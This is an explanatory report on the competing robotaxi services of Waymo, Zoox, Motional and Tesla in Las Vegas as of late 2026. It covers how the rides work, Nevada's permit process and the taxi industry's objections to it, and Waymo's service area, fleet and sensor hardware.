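# Waymo's Las Vegas launch and its robotaxi competition with Zoox and Motional

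## What is a robotaxi, and why are several companies running them in Las Vegas?

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers on request while software does the driving. For the customer, it works much like ordinary ride-hailing, with a phone app, a pickup point and a fare. As of early December 2026, Waymo, Zoox and Motional sell rides in Las Vegas, Nevada, in cars with no human driver on board. Few other US cities have three or more driverless services competing for riders, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). Zoox began charging fares in August, and Waymo opened to the public in September. Motional kept a human at the wheel of every car until December.

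### How a trip works

Motional's passengers book through the ride-hailing company Uber. When a rider requests one of four ordinary ride types, the Uber app may offer a robotaxi instead of a car with a human driver. Uber (2026) promised to notify riders each time and let them switch back to a human driver. A rider who accepts follows the car on a live map and unlocks it with the phone. A recorded welcome with seat belt instructions plays when the door opens, and the rider starts the trip from the app or a touchscreen (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). The screen then shows the route and a drawing of what the sensors have detected, such as traffic signals, cyclists and construction cones. At the destination, the car pulls over where stopping is permitted. Waymo and Zoox trips follow roughly the same order.

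During the drive, cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) send data to a computer in the car. The software compares this data with a detailed map the company made beforehand, identifies other road users, predicts their movements, and sets the steering and speed. Waymo calls its combination of sensors, computers and software the Waymo Driver.

Each company picks up and drops off riders only within a mapped zone, called its service area, which can be very small. When Zoox opened to the public in September 2025, its riders could choose from five places: Resorts World, Topgolf, New York-New York, Luxor and Area 15 (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service*, 2025). The longest trip was about 3 miles, according to the Butler Eagle.

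A robotaxi's operational design domain is the full set of conditions, including location, roads, speeds, weather and hours, for which its developer has designed the driving system. The developer sets these limits, and regulators can add others. For example, federal conditions bar Zoox's cars from using roads posted above 45 mph and from driving in heavy rain, snow or thick leaves, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon’s Zoox starts charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* (2026), a newsletter item summarising The Wall Street Journal. A hotel inside the service area can therefore be temporarily out of reach during a storm.

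The operational design domain is also part of what defines "SAE Level 4", a phrase used in most company announcements. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system drives without human backup and must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails, but it operates only within set conditions, a restriction that Level 5 would remove.

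A Level 4 car may still have an employee at the wheel, because the grade describes what the system's designers intend it to do. In its March 2026 announcement, Motional described its robotaxi as "SAE Level 4-capable" and said that a "vehicle operator" would, for the time being, monitor the road from behind the steering wheel.

That employee is a safety operator, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take control. Waymo uses the term "specialist", and reporters often write "safety driver". A fully driverless car has no one in it whose job is to drive or take over. The distinction matters when a company cites its experience. Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that Motional logged more than 1 million miles in a pilot that had safety operators in the driver's seat from 2022. Those miles are stronger evidence of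 how the system drives with a person ready to correct it than of how it will drive alone.

Even a fully driverless service employs people to watch over its cars. These remote assistance workers advise a car or talk to its riders when it needs help. If a delivery truck blocks the lane and the software finds no acceptable way past, the car can stop and send its camera images to a remote worker, who confirms that the way is clear or suggests a path. The software usually still does the steering.

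The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are the US rules for vehicle equipment. Regulators wrote some of them for cars with a human driver's controls. Motional's car has those controls and meets the standards. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company needed an exemption before it could charge for rides, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, granted the exemption, which covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years, according to Roy and Sriram (2026) in *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week*. FMVSS certification covers equipment such as brakes, lights and belts, so it doesn't guarantee that the software drives well.

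### The companies

Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Waymo. TechSpot called Waymo the clear leader among US operators, with service in 15 cities. Most of Waymo's Las Vegas cars are Ojais, electric vans built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. Herger (2026) noted in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* that this was the first Waymo fleet made up mainly of Ojais. Riders book the cars in Waymo's own app.

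Amazon owns Zoox, whose small electric vehicle seats four passengers in two rows facing each other. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Rides to Public in Las Vegas* (2025) described its public debut as the first in the US for a purpose-built robotaxi without driver controls. Riders book in the Zoox app. Since November 2026, they have also been able to book rides through Uber, according to Modern Robotics' *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026).

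Hyundai Motor Group owns a majority of Motional, which runs a version of the Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric crossover also sold to private buyers. Motional has no consumer app, so all its Las Vegas riders book through Uber. Uber no longer develops its own self-driving system and works with several companies that do.

More robotaxis may come to Las Vegas. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* that Tesla lists the city among its next destinations, and that by mid-September Nevada had authorised Tesla and Uber to deploy several thousand additional robotaxis.

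### The Strip, Downtown and the airport

So far, the companies compete almost entirely within a narrow band of the Las Vegas Valley. The Strip is the roughly four-mile stretch of Las Vegas Boulevard where the largest casino resorts stand. Downtown, the older casino district around Fremont Street, is a short drive north. Harry Reid International Airport is beside the southern part of the Strip, only a few miles' drive from many of the big hotels. Town Square, a shopping district that Motional serves, is also near the airport.

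Most of the Strip lies outside the City of Las Vegas in unincorporated Clark County, land that belongs to no city and that the county governs directly. On Las Vegas Boulevard, the city limit is at Sahara Avenue, at the northern end of the resort corridor. Downtown is inside the city. The county owns the airport and runs it through the Clark County Department of Aviation.

Mayor Shelley Berkley praised Waymo in the company's announcement of its plans (Waymo, 2025), but her city includes Downtown and very little of the Strip. Herger reports that the service area at opening reached north along the Strip as far as Sahara Avenue, so a passenger could ride past almost all of the area's famous casinos without entering the city itself.

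### Why operators choose the city, and what makes it hard

The most obvious attraction of Las Vegas is the number of people who need rides. The city had 38,545,700 visitors in 2025, or more than 105,000 a day, according to the official count by the Las Vegas Convention and Visitors Authority (LVCVA, 2026) as of 29 January 2026. That was 7.5% fewer than the year before. Waymo's announcement cited "40+ million annual visitors", which fits 2024 (about 41.7 million, calculated from LVCVA's percentage) better than the year in which Waymo used it. The decline may have stopped. Las Vegas had 3.45 million visitors in October 2026, 1.3% more than a year earlier, according to Focal News' *Las Vegas October Visitation Rises 1.3% as Convention Attendance Jumps 11.5%* (2026).

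The airport handled about 55.0 million passengers in 2025, counting arrivals and departures. That figure includes residents and people passing through as well as tourists. Visitors who fly in don't have a car at hand, so they are natural customers for taxis.

Demand is also unusually even. Monthly visitor numbers in 2025 ranged from 3.0 million in February to 3.4 million in May. Hotels filled 88.8% of their rooms at weekends and 76.6% midweek. Visitors are on the streets at all hours, too, which TechSpot connected to robotaxi economics. A company has to pay for sensors, computers and maps before it collects any fares, and a car that works almost around the clock earns that money back sooner than one that stands idle overnight.

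The argument is sound, but it applies only to a service that runs around the clock. Dnistran reported that Motional's fully driverless cars initially run from noon to 10 p.m., so for now they miss the late-night business the city is best known for. Motional plans to extend the hours.

Dry weather helps more directly, because rain and spray can degrade what cameras and lidar detect, and snow hides lane markings. Las Vegas typically gets only about four inches of rain a year, so an operator with a rule against driving in heavy rain loses few working hours. In Denver, by contrast, winter is a constraint, and Waymo has warned that severe weather could force it to suspend service.

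Demand for rides in Las Vegas is also concentrated in a few places. The area had 150,300 hotel rooms at the end of 2025, many of them in very large resorts, and visitors travel between those resorts, the convention halls, the arenas and the airport. A company can therefore reach many people with only a few stops, as Zoox did when it started with five. Trips of a few miles on city streets also suit vehicles that have to stay off faster roads. In its announcement, Waymo gave another reason for choosing Las Vegas, which was that driving conditions there resemble those in cities where it already operated. It also described improving road safety as a purpose of its service overall.

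The same features also make the city harder for robotaxis to operate in. The sunshine brings heat, with average July afternoons above 100°F (38°C). Batteries, on-board computers and passengers all need cooling, which uses up charge even while a car is waiting for its next customer.

Crowds are probably the harder problem. In *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, Laura Major (2026), Motional's chief executive, listed what the cars encounter in a casino pickup zone, including people, luggage, cars, vans, shuttles "and their doors", and other companies' autonomous vehicles. Major was confident that the system could handle all this, though at the time each car still had a safety operator. Riders also have to find the right car among dozens. Zoox's vehicles use lights and sounds to help them, and in 2025 the company also posted staff at its stops.

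Events make these problems worse for a few hours at a time. A game or concert at Allegiant Stadium, just west of the Strip, leaves tens of thousands of people looking for transport at once. In response, Waymo (2026) announced a partnership in August with the stadium and its football team, the Las Vegas Raiders, that gives Waymo riders a dedicated pickup and drop-off area with signs to guide them.

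Outside the stadium, where robotaxis can stop depends a good deal on access to private driveways. The main entrance of a Strip resort usually opens onto the resort's own land, often well back from the Boulevard, and the owner can decide which vehicles stop there and where. The list of stops that Uber published for Motional in March reflects this. On the Strip it named designated places such as the rideshare zones at Resorts World and Encore, whereas Downtown and at Town Square the cars could use the curb. A hotel can therefore be inside a robotaxi's service area even if the car cannot reach its front door.

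### Timeline, November 2025 to December 2026

Zoox was already giving the public free rides when this sequence begins, and had been since 10 September 2025.

- 3 November 2025: Waymo announces that it will open in Las Vegas the following summer.
- 13 March 2026: Motional's robotaxis become available on Uber, with a safety operator in every car.
- 8 July 2026: Waymo (2026) announces that it will soon drive in Las Vegas without a specialist at the wheel, at first for employees only.
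- 30 July 2026: NHTSA clears Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle without human controls. This is the date in the report by Funk and O'Neil (2026); Fox 10 Phoenix gave 31 July.
- 10 August 2026: Zoox begins charging fares in Las Vegas.
- 3 September 2026: Zoox starts trips between the airport and the Strip, its first airport service, as reported in Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport*.
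- 14 September 2026: Waymo opens fully driverless rides to the public, at first around the Strip, as Chen (2026), in *Waymo's robotaxis are now available in Las Vegas*, reported. Motional's cars still have safety operators.
- November 2026: Zoox joins the Uber app in Las Vegas.
- 2 December 2026: Motional removes its safety operators and begins fully driverless rides on Uber.

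## Who decides which companies may charge for driverless rides?

The state of Nevada mostly decides. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approves autonomous vehicles for public roads, and the three commissioners of the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) license companies to sell rides in them. To serve Harry Reid International Airport, a company also needs the consent of the Clark County Department of Aviation. On 20 August 2026 the NTA approved three companies for a combined total of up to 7,000 cars. That vote opened the way for Waymo's launch in September and probably, through Uber, for Motional's driverless rides in December.

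### From test plates to a paying passenger

A company starts by applying to the DMV. Tesla applied for a testing registration on 3 September 2025, and the department sent it a certificate and autonomous licence plates nine days later, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. The certificate covered only testing. Tesla later completed a second DMV procedure, for operating on public roads, in which a company submits documents and certifies its own compliance, EVMagz reported. After completing both procedures, Tesla still could not charge for rides.

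To charge for driverless rides, a company needs a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA). The permit originated in the Nevada Legislature's *AB69*, a 2017 bill that modelled the rules for driverless rides on those for ride-hailing companies. Under the resulting law, chapter 706B of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a permit holder is called an "autonomous vehicle network company", meaning one that "for compensation, connects a passenger to a fully autonomous vehicle".

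Zoox gave free rides in Las Vegas for 11 months before it charged a fare, and on a plain reading free rides fall outside the definition. The definition also depends on who connects the passenger to the car. The company that needs the permit may therefore be the one with the app, even if another company builds and maintains the vehicles, which explains why Uber applied.

Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Permit required for companies* (2019), no such company may do business in the state without a permit. The NTA has limited room to refuse one, because the statutes' *Issuance and scope of permit* requires it to issue the permit within 30 days once it has a complete application and finds that the company meets the requirements.

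A separate state agency, the Taxicab Authority, regulates taxis in Clark County and limits how many may operate. Regulation also fixes their fares. These rules are part of chapter 706, and the law forbids the NTA from applying any of that chapter to driverless companies.

An NTA permit can include the airport in a company's approved area, but the company's cars may not serve it until the Department of Aviation agrees. Zoox also needed its federal exemption.

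### The vote of 20 August 2026

The Nevada Transportation Authority (NTA) unanimously approved applications from Tesla Robotaxi, Waymo and Aviari Services, according to *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026), an announcement by its parent department, the Nevada Department of Business & Industry. The table combines the ceilings in that announcement with dates and permit numbers from the NTA's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026), whose supporting papers include draft orders and the objectors' filings.

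| Applicant | Date of application | Most vehicles in first 12 months | Permit number |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Tesla Robotaxi | 11 May 2026 | 5,000 | 002 |
| Waymo | 8 June 2026 | 1,000 | 003 |
| Aviari Services | 10 July 2026 | 1,000 | 004 |

Each company received the limit it had asked for, so the limits are not an official estimate of how many driverless cars Las Vegas needs or how many its roads can handle.

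A company may also run fewer cars than its permit allows. Zoox had about 50 cars in the city in August, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, although it had applied to run up to 100. The draft orders for the August approvals also require a company to supply a sworn statement about each vehicle's operational inspection, along with an annual inspection report. A company with permission for 1,000 cars can therefore put only 80 on the road if it has paperwork for only 80.

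Before taking paying passengers, a company must also file its rates and tell the NTA when its customer app is ready, so that staff can check the app against the rules. It must carry the required insurance, comply with rules on accessibility, discrimination and receipts, keep maintenance and repair records, and report crashes. It needs the NTA's approval before changing its operational design domain, service area boundary or operating parameters.

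The commissioners also required a 24-hour emergency contact for first responders. The draft orders for Waymo and Aviari had no such condition, so the commissioners seem to have added it at or shortly before the meeting. The requirement is modest, but it relates to a concern taxi companies raised in July about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews.

The official documents differ on the deadline. The department's announcement gives each company 120 days from the issue of its permit to begin operations. The draft orders gave each company 120 days from the date of the order to satisfy the conditions, after which the NTA's deputy commissioner could cancel the order and dismiss the application. If the final orders kept that wording and carry the date of the meeting, that deadline is 18 December 2026. Waymo met the deadline under either version, since it opened to the public 25 days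 after the vote.

### Which permit covers Zoox, and which covers Motional?

The NTA's papers describe Aviari as a wholly owned subsidiary of Uber Technologies. The draft order for its permit lets it carry passengers in Clark County in up to 1,000 fully autonomous vehicles and doesn't name a carmaker. Ranked News' *Tesla, Uber, and Waymo all get the OK* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, linked the 1,000 vehicles to Uber's partnerships with both Motional and Zoox. The order is broad enough to cover both companies' vehicles, but that doesn't prove that both companies rely on it.

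Motional probably runs its driverless rides under Aviari's permit. Its Las Vegas riders all book through Uber, and it removed its safety operators 104 days after the vote on Aviari. The permit numbers also support this. Tesla, Waymo and Aviari hold 002, 003 and 004, which leaves one earlier number, most likely held by Zoox. Unless Motional obtained its own permit in the autumn, its driverless rides must run under Aviari's.

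Zoox had applied in its own name long before. The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2025) records its request to run up to 100 vehicles in a specified part of Clark County, under a docket number that dates from December 2024. By August 2026 Zoox held a state permit for 100 robotaxis, according to *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada* (Herger, 2026). It began charging under that permit on 10 August, once the federal exemption had removed the remaining obstacle. It cannot have started under Uber's permit, because the commissioners did not vote on Aviari until ten days later.

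It is less clear whose permit covers the Zoox rides that Uber has sold since November, and the draft order for Aviari doesn't settle the question. The Nevada Administrative Code's *Use of vehicles beyond scope of authority prohibited* bars a company's cars from operating beyond that company's own authority, even if a broker resells the rides. If Zoox provides the Uber trips under its own permit, selling them through Uber's app doesn't let it serve more territory or run more cars. If the trips come under Aviari's permit, Zoox could in principle grow past 100 vehicles with Uber's help.

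### Why the press reported 8,000 vehicles

The NTA's agenda and the department's announcement both list 5,000 for Tesla, 1,000 for Waymo and 1,000 for Aviari, which add up to 7,000. Ranked News gave the same three figures but a total of 8,000, and Herger put 8,000 in a headline above a table that adds up to 7,000. Herger's post links to the TechCrunch report that Ranked News summarised, so both probably repeat the same mistake.

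The source of the extra 1,000 is unclear. Someone may have counted Uber's allowance twice, once for Motional and once for Zoox. Adding Zoox's older permit doesn't explain the difference, since that brings the total to only 7,100.

### Tesla's 10 cars, and its 5,000

Tesla asked for up to 5,000 vehicles and for access to both Harry Reid and the smaller Henderson Executive Airport, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Notice of Application* (2026). On 19 August Popa reported that Tesla had received permission for 10 vehicles. The next day the authority approved 5,000. The numbers differ because they come from different stages of the same application.

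The headline about 10 cars accurately reported the limit in Tesla's interim permit, which was dated 27 July and had one day left to run when the headline appeared. The permit confined Tesla to the Strip corridor, barred it from carrying passengers on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and banned pickups at the airport or within a quarter of a mile of it without the airport operator's permission. Tesla had to display the word "Robotaxi" on every car, tell riders before each trip that the vehicle was driverless, and report any accident, system failure or loss of data connection within five working days. The Nevada Transportation Authority had stated in the order behind the permit that this approval neither limited nor guaranteed the final one.

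One interim condition required "appropriate human supervision" in line with SAE standards. Popa noted that Fortune saw this as a step back from how Tesla operates elsewhere. The permit did not specify whether the supervisor had to sit in the car, but the required notice to riders about a driverless vehicle suggests that remote supervision might have been enough.

The August approval replaced the interim order, according to EVWire. EVWire also reported that Eric Early, chief engineer of Tesla's Cybercab, told the commissioners during the four-hour session that a Nevada fleet of about 2,500 within a year would make the company "extremely happy". That figure is half the ceiling and a hope rather than a schedule. The first cars will be Model Ys, Tesla's ordinary electric crossover, followed by Cybercabs, which Tesla designed as robotaxis.

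Loupia reported that Tesla still listed Las Vegas among its next destinations in mid-September, so it had apparently not opened to the public there by then. It is uncertain whether Tesla has carried paying passengers in the city since. The Nevada Transportation Authority lists Tesla as carrier number 002, but that doesn't settle this, because the 10-car interim permit had the same number. Tesla would have to meet the remaining conditions before it could use the larger allowance.

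### The taxi companies' case, and the answers

The strongest opposition in the Nevada Transportation Authority's papers came from a group of taxi businesses that includes Nevada Yellow Cab, Nevada Checker Cab and Nevada Star Cab. Together they run more than 1,000 cabs. On 16 July they asked to intervene in Waymo's case, which would have let them present evidence as a party. In August they filed a similar request and a formal protest against Aviari.

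The companies opposing the applications argued mainly about the number of vehicles. Clark County has about 3,530 authorised taxis, and the state has restricted that number for decades on the theory that too many cabs bring congestion, poor service and failing businesses. The three driverless applications together were for almost twice as many vehicles. The companies argued that if the limit on taxis makes sense, it should also apply to robotaxis that take the same passengers on the same trips. They warned that approval could destroy their industry and put thousands of employees out of work.

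Waymo's lawyers replied that the limit on taxis comes from chapter 706, which does not apply to driverless companies. They pointed out that the driverless rules already give cabs some protection. For example, a robotaxi on call generally may not stand within 50 feet of a taxi stand, and its operator may not solicit passengers. They also argued that Waymo was not in the same on-demand market as taxis. That claim is hard to accept because, although the two are booked differently, a visitor leaving a concert will choose between them.

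But Waymo had the stronger legal case. On 28 July, Vaughn Hartung, the NTA's chairman, rejected the taxi companies' request to intervene. He found that they had applied too early, because intervention is available only at a hearing and nobody had called one. More fundamentally, the Legislature had written the unequal treatment they objected to into the statute, and the NTA could not restore the taxi rules by other means. Hartung rejected the filings against Aviari on 14 August, a day after they arrived, on much the same grounds.

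The companies' second argument was about safety. They cited three recent episodes: a recall of nearly all of Waymo's US fleet after cars drove into closed highway construction zones, Waymo cars getting stuck in crowds around San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and a letter in which federal regulators demanded information about driverless cars that had obstructed emergency crews. Las Vegas also has roadworks and enormous events. Waymo answered that running taxis gives a company no expertise in automated driving, and that press clippings added nothing to what the authorities already knew.

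Hartung did not dispute the incidents but ruled them legally irrelevant at this stage, because an applicant's past safety performance is not among the criteria for a first permit. The NTA can inspect vehicles, attach conditions, and later suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV is responsible for requirements for the driving technology itself, as Hartung noted in the Aviari ruling, but in the DMV procedure that Tesla completed, the company certifies itself. A company can therefore start carrying paying passengers in Nevada without any state body assessing how well its software has driven elsewhere. The taxi companies had a commercial motive for raising this point, but it is a fair one.

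The taxi companies also objected to secrecy. They requested Waymo's application on 30 June and received a heavily redacted copy on 14 July, two days before the deadline for protests. When they filed against Aviari, they had received nothing. They complained that Waymo had blacked out entire pages, including information about where it planned to operate. Waymo answered that it had redacted only narrow portions and had not withheld any exhibit in full. Hartung examined the unredacted version privately and found every redaction proper.

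The Livery Operator's Association, a trade group, also challenged the redactions in Tesla's application. Tesla had asked the NTA to keep the pages it had marked confidential "in perpetuity", including material on pricing, staff training and its plan for introducing the service. The association's lawyer argued that the NTA's own regulations require an applicant to justify each redaction and state how long it should last. For comparison, the association had a complete copy of Lyft's 2015 application, which had been public, though it acknowledged that a different chapter of the law governed that application. Commissioner Louis Csoka upheld Tesla's redactions after a private review. The association appealed to the full NTA on 10 August and asked for a decision before any final vote on Tesla. The commissioners approved Tesla's application ten days later.

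All these filings came from employers, not from the drivers whose jobs are at stake. In the announcement of the vote, Kristopher Sanchez, director of the Nevada Department of Business & Industry, described the state's framework as allowing innovation while keeping oversight. He also supported the NTA's commitment to review the rules as the companies grow and adjust them where safety requires it. Waymo's lawyers had told the taxi companies to take their complaints about competition to the Legislature, whose next regular session begins in February 2027.

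## What did Waymo open in September 2026, and who can ride?

Waymo opened its Las Vegas service on 14 September 2026 with a few dozen vehicles in an area of about 24 square miles around the Strip. It admitted riders in stages from a list of more than 100,000 people, and in late November people in Las Vegas who downloaded the app apparently still had to wait for an invitation. Most of the vehicles are Ojais, which use a newer version of the Waymo Driver than the Jaguars on which the company built its reputation.

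### From the announcement to the first riders

Waymo announced its Las Vegas plans on 3 November 2025, describing them as a return because its cars had visited the city regularly over the years. It promised rides "beginning next summer", with the Strip included from the start and the airport added eventually. Waymo narrowly met that schedule, as the first public rides began about a week before the end of summer.

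Specialists drove the cars during the early work. Secret Las Vegas, a local entertainment site, reported that people might already have spotted them on the Strip, Interstate 15 and Paradise Road, which runs parallel to the Strip to the east. These drives gathered data for Waymo's maps. The software works out exactly where the car is by matching the maps with what the sensors detect, according to the trade publication Automotive Dive. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several feet, enough to put a car in the wrong lane. Waymo therefore has to map a street before it can offer rides there, and a new city takes months of preparation.

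Reports differ slightly on when Waymo began driving without specialists in Las Vegas. On 8 July 2026, Waymo wrote that it would "soon" do so in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. EVWire reported the same day that driverless rides in Las Vegas had already begun and that the other three cities would follow within weeks. In September, Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, also reported that Las Vegas had switched in July. Las Vegas was probably the first of the four to switch, on or very close to 8 July.

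For about the next ten weeks, the passengers were Waymo employees and, according to Electrek, some invited guests. At that stage, Waymo gave no date for opening to the public (Quartz, 2026). In August it was still asking Raiders fans to register their interest in the app. Nevada gave it permission to charge for rides on 20 August, as Moon reported in *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* (2026).

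### Where the cars go

The service area covers 24 square miles, as Waymo confirmed in October. It runs from Boulder Junction, south of the main resorts, along the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from the edge of Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) gives these boundaries but misstates the area as "nearly 24 miles".

These boundaries leave out Downtown. Fremont Street is about two miles north of Sahara Avenue, so a Waymo rider who wants to see the old casinos there has to finish the trip some other way. Most of the suburbs are outside too, including Henderson to the southeast, Summerlin to the west and North Las Vegas, and the service area reaches only the edge of Spring Valley. These place names describe the boundary only roughly, so a rider near it would need to check the exact address in the app.

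The 24-square-mile service area may be enough for a tourist staying on the Strip. It is much less useful to residents, whom Waymo had also promised a reliable way to get to work and run errands. A casino worker who lives in Henderson can't commute by Waymo because Henderson is outside the service area. People in the apartment districts just east of the Strip are better served.

The area is also small for Waymo. The company started in Denver two weeks earlier with 60 square miles, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026). Its service covers 315 square miles in metropolitan Phoenix, its oldest market. On 27 October, Waymo announced nearly 250 additional square miles across five cities, but Las Vegas was not among them. The company says it plans to serve more of the region over time but has not given dates.

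Waymo's Las Vegas trips probably stay off the freeways, including Interstate 15, which runs along the western side of the Strip and is often the quickest way from one end to the other. Waymo's specialists drove on it during testing, but the company usually adds public freeway rides later. In Dallas, Waymo was only about to start driverless freeway tests in August 2026, six months after its first public riders there, and called those tests "the final step" before offering the routes to customers.

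Hoodline (2026), a local news site citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that Waymo temporarily suspended all its freeway driving in May while engineers worked on how the software handles construction zones and severe weather. On its notices page, Waymo has announced freeway access for riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Miami, but it had posted nothing similar for Las Vegas by 24 November. Without the freeway, a trip from the southern resorts to Sahara Avenue has to use Las Vegas Boulevard or the streets beside it, with their traffic lights.

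### What "public" meant

In July, Waymo's passengers had some connection with the company. In September, it opened the service to members of the public with no such connection, though they still needed an invitation. On its *Announcements* page for riders, Waymo said it was "gradually adding riders in Las Vegas" and asked people to download the app and wait for their turn. Popa reported that more than 100,000 people had registered interest, which would be more than 2,000 per vehicle if Waymo had 50 vehicles at the time.

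Press reports often failed to distinguish limited access from access for everyone. When Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September, Electrek wrote that "anyone can hail a ride" there. But in *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), Waymo promised only to offer access to more people over time as it worked towards "opening our service to everyone".

Waymo used nearly the same phrase about Las Vegas on 21 October, when it added the airport. It wrote that current riders could now travel there and that it would gradually welcome more people "before opening to everyone". This may refer only to airport trips, but the notices from the same period suggest that the whole service still had a waiting list.

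Waymo apparently had still not opened Las Vegas to everyone at the end of November. On 11 November, its *Where you can go* page listed Las Vegas among the cities where it was gradually adding riders, but the page was out of date, because it also listed Houston, which Waymo had opened to everyone on 20 August. Waymo's notices page is a better guide. Waymo posted there when it opened Houston, and again in October for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. As of 24 November it had posted no such notice for Las Vegas, though that could have changed in the less than two weeks before early December.

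The time between Waymo's first riders in a city and its full opening there varies. It was six weeks in San Diego and Tampa, and about six months in Dallas and Houston. By the end of those six months, Waymo had admitted nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. A waiting list can therefore move quickly, and many people who registered in Las Vegas may already have been admitted, though Waymo has not published how many.

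Waymo also hasn't explained why Las Vegas is taking longer than San Diego, which opened two weeks earlier. The small fleet is a plausible reason. If even 1% of the visitors who arrive each day opened the app, riders would face long waits for a few dozen vans at every busy hour.

Admitting riders in stages is a particular drawback in a city that depends on tourism, because someone visiting for three nights can't wait a month for access as a resident can. Waymo acknowledged the problem indirectly in Dallas, where it presented the full opening as a new way for tourists to get around. Until Waymo opens fully in Las Vegas, it makes sense for visitors to register well in advance and have another way to travel.

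### How many vehicles Waymo has

Waymo started with "a few dozen vehicles" and planned to add more, according to a launch-day Reuters story carried by KSL, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. The company has apparently not given a figure for the city since. Its state permit allows up to 1,000 vehicles in the first year, so the permit is unlikely to limit the fleet for now.

The supply of Ojais may limit Waymo's expansion. Waymo had only about 300 of the vans in commercial service in August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). They were carrying passengers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and Waymo would soon need vans for three more cities.

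In November 2025, KTNV's *Waymo expands robotaxi services to Las Vegas* described a planned mix of Zeekr RTs, as the Ojai was then called, and older electric Jaguar I-Pace cars. Ten months later, Ojais made up most of the fleet. Herger described Las Vegas as the first Waymo fleet with an Ojai majority, but Popa counted Denver and San Diego as well. Popa's version fits better with Electrek's report that riders in both cities were getting the Zeekr-built van when service opened on 1 September.

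Las Vegas is a small part of Waymo's rapid national expansion. Waymo counted 14 cities on 1 September, as did Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, which makes Las Vegas the fifteenth. Herger counted 16 metropolitan areas on launch day, but 15 is better supported. Waymo's own list in November had 15 entries, and the 11 areas Quartz named in July plus the four newest cities also total 15. Electrek reported that Waymo's territory passed 1,400 square miles in May, so Las Vegas would account for less than 2% of it. Waymo aimed to reach 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026.

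### The Ojai

The Ojai, pronounced "Oh, hi", has room for four passengers. Zeekr builds the van, and Waymo adds its own sensors and computers at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. Waymo began carrying public passengers in the Ojai in late spring 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

The Ojai differs from the Jaguar I-Pace mainly because Waymo planned it around passengers. The Jaguar is an ordinary consumer luxury car with sensors added afterwards. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) describes the Ojai's doors as "elevator-like", with a low step and a completely flat floor behind them. The flat floor helps people with suitcases or stiff knees, both common in Las Vegas. The cabin has three large screens and, according to EV Magazine's *Meet the Ojai*, Braille markings and grab bars.

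Passengers can talk to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can change the cabin temperature or answer questions about places along the route. Gemini is separate from the Waymo Driver.

Other changes mainly benefit the operator. Waymo says the interior is easier to clean, the battery is larger and charges faster, and mechanics can replace parts in modules, as Electrek reported. Each change shortens the time a van spends in the depot. In a fleet of a few dozen, even two or three more vans on the road on a Saturday night would noticeably shorten waiting times.

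On 6 October Waymo announced a new version of its van with a silver exterior, soft leatherette seats with matching seat belts, a carpeted floor, trim in contrasting colours, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger. Waymo was then testing the silver vans on the road and planned to put them into service "in the coming weeks" in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. It mentioned no change to the sensors or driving software, so passengers should expect the silver vans to drive the same way as the earlier version.

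### The sixth-generation Waymo Driver

The Jaguars carry the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and the Ojais the sixth. Waymo presented the sixth generation in August 2024 (Waymo, 2024) and began driverless operation with it in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). According to Waymo (2026), the aims of the redesign included lowering the cost, fitting several types of vehicle and coping with extreme winter weather. Waymo is testing the system on a third vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Motional also uses.

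The most visible change is that the new system has far fewer sensors.

| Sensors on each vehicle | Fifth generation (Jaguar) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

Electrek reported the camera and lidar numbers, along with a 42% reduction in total sensors. Waymo probably did not cut the number of radars, although some reports, including EV Magazine's, say it did. Going from 40 sensors to 23 is a reduction of 42.5%, which matches the published percentage only if the Jaguar also had six radars. Neither total includes the exterior microphones, which Waymo calls external audio receivers.

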